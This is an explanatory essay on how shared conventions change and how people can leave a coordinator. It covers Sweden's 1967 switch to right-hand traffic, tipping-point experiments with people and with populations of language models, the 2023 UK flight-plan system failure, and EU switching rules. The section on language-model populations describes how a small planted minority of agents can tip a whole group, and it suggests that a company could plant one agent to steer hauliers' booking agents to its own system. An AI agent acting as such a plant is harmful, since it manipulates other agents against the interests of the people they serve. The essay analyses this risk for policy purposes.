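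Popular Science describes a scene repeated across Sweden when the country switched to driving on the right. At 4:50 in the morning, a taxi driver stopped, crossed to the right-hand side, stopped again and waited ten minutes before driving on. Most of the country closed its roads to traffic for only five hours, though Stockholm closed its roads for 28.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right cost over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million, or roughly 5 per cent of what the country spent on motor transport in a year. The government raised nearly all of it through a temporary tax on vehicles. Officials had estimated the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because prices rose and Stockholm also improved its streets during the change. But each new bus and junction built for driving on the left added to the cost of switching.

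In the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the time of year, while total accidents were about average. More cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first few weeks. The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011) reports 125 accidents on the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and a return to the old accident rate within two years. The forum post *H Day* gives about four years. Both accounts describe a temporary fall, which fits the explanation that drivers were being careful and the government had lowered speed limits.

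No group of drivers could have started Sweden's switch to driving on the right on its own. If a quarter of Swedes had moved to the right, everyone would have been worse off than under either rule. The switch required a coordinator that people already followed. The government could set a date because Swedes already expected one another to obey its traffic laws, and it used that expectation to change which side they expected others to drive on.

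It is harder to say whether the government should have overruled the referendum. Nearly two months after the change, 57 per cent of people in an opinion poll approved of it and 20 per cent opposed it. Baldwin wondered whether this was only acceptance of the inevitable. By then everyone had learned to keep right and paid the tax, so even someone who had voted against the change had good reason to prefer not to go back. This makes the poll weak evidence of a mandate. A better argument for Parliament's authority is that voters had elected it and could remove it.

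### How large a minority has to be

Conventions can also change without a government, if enough people insist on a new one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

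The researchers then added people who always typed a different name. When they made up 21 per cent of the group or less, on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra person typing the new name made the difference.

The researchers explain the sudden change with a model in which each player does whatever would have worked best with about their last twelve partners. Suppose that a player switches once most of those twelve have used the new name. If 15 per cent of the group insist on the new name, about one player in 1,500 will have met enough of them to switch at any given time. If 25 per cent insist on it, about one in 70 will. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a few early changes can spread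 to the whole group. Players with shorter memories switch more easily, because a few partners are more likely than many to include a chance majority using the new name.

Centola and colleagues say the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. Their players had no attachment to a name they had learned minutes earlier, and the new name worked just as well. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) finds in simulations that the threshold also depends on who meets whom. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a larger laboratory study in which people's preferences shifted gradually, so they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning an old norm against the pressure to conform.

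A committed minority would probably find hauliers harder to win over than these players, because hauliers can see how many crews use each system, while the players had to judge from chance encounters. In the model with 100 hauliers, 25 who moved to the rival would each get 37.5 instead of 100, and nobody would have reason to follow them. The committed players were working for the researchers, so they didn't mind failing to match most of their partners. At a port, somebody would have to accept the loss from moving first or pay others to accept it.

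### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with no people in it. Each player was a copy of a large language model. It received the rules, its score and a record of its last five rounds, and chose a letter. Players gained 100 points when their letters matched and lost 50 when they didn't. The instructions didn't mention that the player belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 players choosing among ten letters settled on one, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

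Groups of Llama 3.1 copies showed a preference that individual copies did not. A copy with no history chose Q and M about equally often, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The group preference came from how the model responded to mixed experiences. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M went on to choose M 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this accumulated as the copies interacted.

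The researchers then started groups in which everyone already agreed on one letter and added copies that always played the other. The table shows how many of these copies it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | Size of group | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
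| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter by themselves. Each figure comes from only three to ten runs, with identical copies of a model, random pairings and arbitrary letters. The models are now several generations old, and the Llama 3 groups also had shorter memories. The results support the claim that the threshold varies greatly, but they don't establish its value for any system in use. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in newer experiments. In one population, 3 per cent of its members could move the group from one word to another, but more than 63 per cent were needed to move it back.

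Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models, when asked, responded that they were playing a single opponent, and that a model reproducing a memorised outcome would have ignored the committed minority. The second answer is fairly convincing about tipping, but it doesn't show that software agents with real tasks and money at stake would behave the same way.

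If hauliers leave the choice of booking system to software agents, and one agent in fifty can move the rest, the hauliers could easily leave a poor coordinator, but a company could also plant that one agent to move everybody to its own system. If two-thirds of the agents must change, even a bad incumbent is safe. Neither experiment included an incumbent with an owner, who might cut prices or block data to stop people leaving.

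### When the UK's flight-plan program stopped

On 28 August 2023, the program that processes flight plans for the UK's air traffic controllers shut down. Controllers direct the aircraft, but they rely on the program for information about which flights to expect. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) shows that people could take over little of the program's work.

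For each flight, the program has to find where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace. A flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris listed the waypoint DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The European system that distributes flight plans then added more waypoints, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. The UK program took DVL as the exit point but matched it to Devil's Lake, which placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace before its entry. The program shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to the controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. All this took about 20 seconds.

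In a busy hour the program handled 700 to 800 flight plans, and about 900 at peak. Staff typing them in by hand could manage about 60 an hour. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the program rejected. Staff at the other centre, Prestwick, hadn't trained to enter full plans.

Controllers still had up to four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. At 11:00 the authorities limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour. They cut this to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The review found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, so the fallback protected people in the air. It did much less for people on the ground, since the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and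 probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

NATS (En Route) Plc, or NERL, the company that runs the service, told the panel that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 per cent of the program's capacity by hand during the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if these staff could have prevented the whole loss in 2023, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. They couldn't have prevented all of it, and NERL thought that so much typing would cause dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified, but it asked NERL to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

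People had also lost track of how the systems fitted together. NERL's engineers knew the failed program and the system that fed it, but they understood the connection between the two less well than the manufacturer did. They contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer's engineers estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes. A company that wants to be able to do without its coordinator therefore has to keep both some people who understand the coordinator and people who could do its work.

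### Keeping exit open

The port could keep rivals usable by accepting slots from any booking system that uses a common data format. Firms would have to agree on the format and change it together, which would slow improvements. Systems could still read the same data differently. For example, the flight plan that stopped the UK program complied with international standards.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes something like this on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere, with continuous access to it, and must not obstruct switching. The largest messaging services must also, on request, let smaller services exchange messages with theirs, which is close to letting any booking system exchange messages with the port's crews. The European Commission designated Google Maps as a gatekeeper service in 2023. A driver can therefore take her travel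 history to a rival app, but one driver's history is of little use for predicting traffic, and the Act doesn't give the rival other drivers' histories.

A port's booking system would be far too small to fall under that Act. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud software more widely. As adopted, it caps the notice a customer must give before leaving at two months, requires the provider to help with the move, and bans switching charges from January 2027. This helps a port that buys its booking system as a cloud service. It does much less for a single haulier at that port, because she can take her data to another system but the crews would not move with her.

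A manual fallback has to be rehearsed to be worth much, and rehearsals take staff away from other work. The Swedish simulations suggest that practice can do harm when old and new habits conflict, though typing in flight plans is less likely to cause such confusion than changing sides of the road. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and many other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions, and to test them sufficiently. An untested plan is a poor substitute for a tested one, as Spain found with its plans for restarting the grid, which nobody had tested in full.

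A second coordinator offers better protection if it is really different from the first. NERL's backup was in a separate room with its own power supply, which would have helped after a fire or a broken machine but was no use against a fault in shared software. NERL runs different software side by side in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, and says the cost of developing and checking it is the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. At the port, dividing the hauliers between two systems also makes each system less useful. The port could avoid this by moving everyone to the second system for one day a month, but it would have to pay for two systems and accept a few mistakes at each change. No general EU rule requires a port or a city to do this.

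Fixed terms force a decision about whether to replace a coordinator, which would otherwise be postponed. EU rules limit the length of concessions, in which public bodies let companies run works or services and earn their income from them. A concession longer than five years should last no longer than the company reasonably needs to recover its investment with a return. Shorter terms cost more each year. If a system costs £10 million to build, users must pay £2 million a year to cover the cost over five years, but only £1 million a year over ten. A fixed term also achieves little if only the incumbent could bid for the next contract, so the contract should require the incumbent to hand over its data and train its successor.

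The remaining measure is a power to switch everyone at once, as the Swedish Parliament did. It solves the problem that stops individual hauliers from switching, and it could be cheap if the new system is ready. But whoever held this power could also move all the hauliers to a worse system, so it needs the same mandate and opportunities for challenge as a coordinator. EU law has no general power of this kind. If a gatekeeper systematically breaks the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can order changes to its business and even break it up, but it can't choose a replacement and require users to move there.

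### Testing whether people can still leave

We can test whether a booking system is replaceable by asking who could replace it, how long that would take, and what people would lose in the meantime. The answers differ greatly between the cases. Asking whether people have to use the system is a weaker test, because its owner can always point out that they don't.

| What people would be leaving | Who could replace it | How long it takes | What it costs |
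|---|---|---|---|
| **A navigation app** | Any driver, for herself | About a minute | Almost nothing |
| **Driving on the left in Sweden** | Parliament | Just over four years from the vote | Over 600 million kronor |
| **The UK's flight-plan program in 2023** | Staff at seven terminals | They could start at once | Over 90 per cent of capacity |

The first answer should name somebody with the legal right and the skills to do the job. "The market" is not an answer if no rival has ever run a port. If the hauliers would have to switch together, the port could invite each haulier to sign a promise to switch that takes effect only if, say, 66 others sign too, so she loses nothing if too few do. If hardly anyone signs, either the rival isn't worth switching to or the hauliers don't trust the promise, and the port can ask them which.

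Timing has to be tested in a drill, and an easy drill will be misleading. If NERL had switched off its program for an hour, the stored data would have hidden most of the problem. At a quiet time of night, 60 plans an hour might have looked adequate. The drill therefore has to cover a busy day and last longer than any stored data, which usually means running it in simulation. It also has to be repeated, because staff leave and traffic grows.

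A regulator should count losses separately for different users. If a fallback handles half of the port's lorries and the large firms always go first, the port loses half its traffic, but a small firm may lose all of its own. The regulator should also consider who produced the figures it uses. The estimate of 200 extra staff came from NERL, which would have had to hire them, and an owner who doesn't want to pay for an exit has a reason to overstate its cost.
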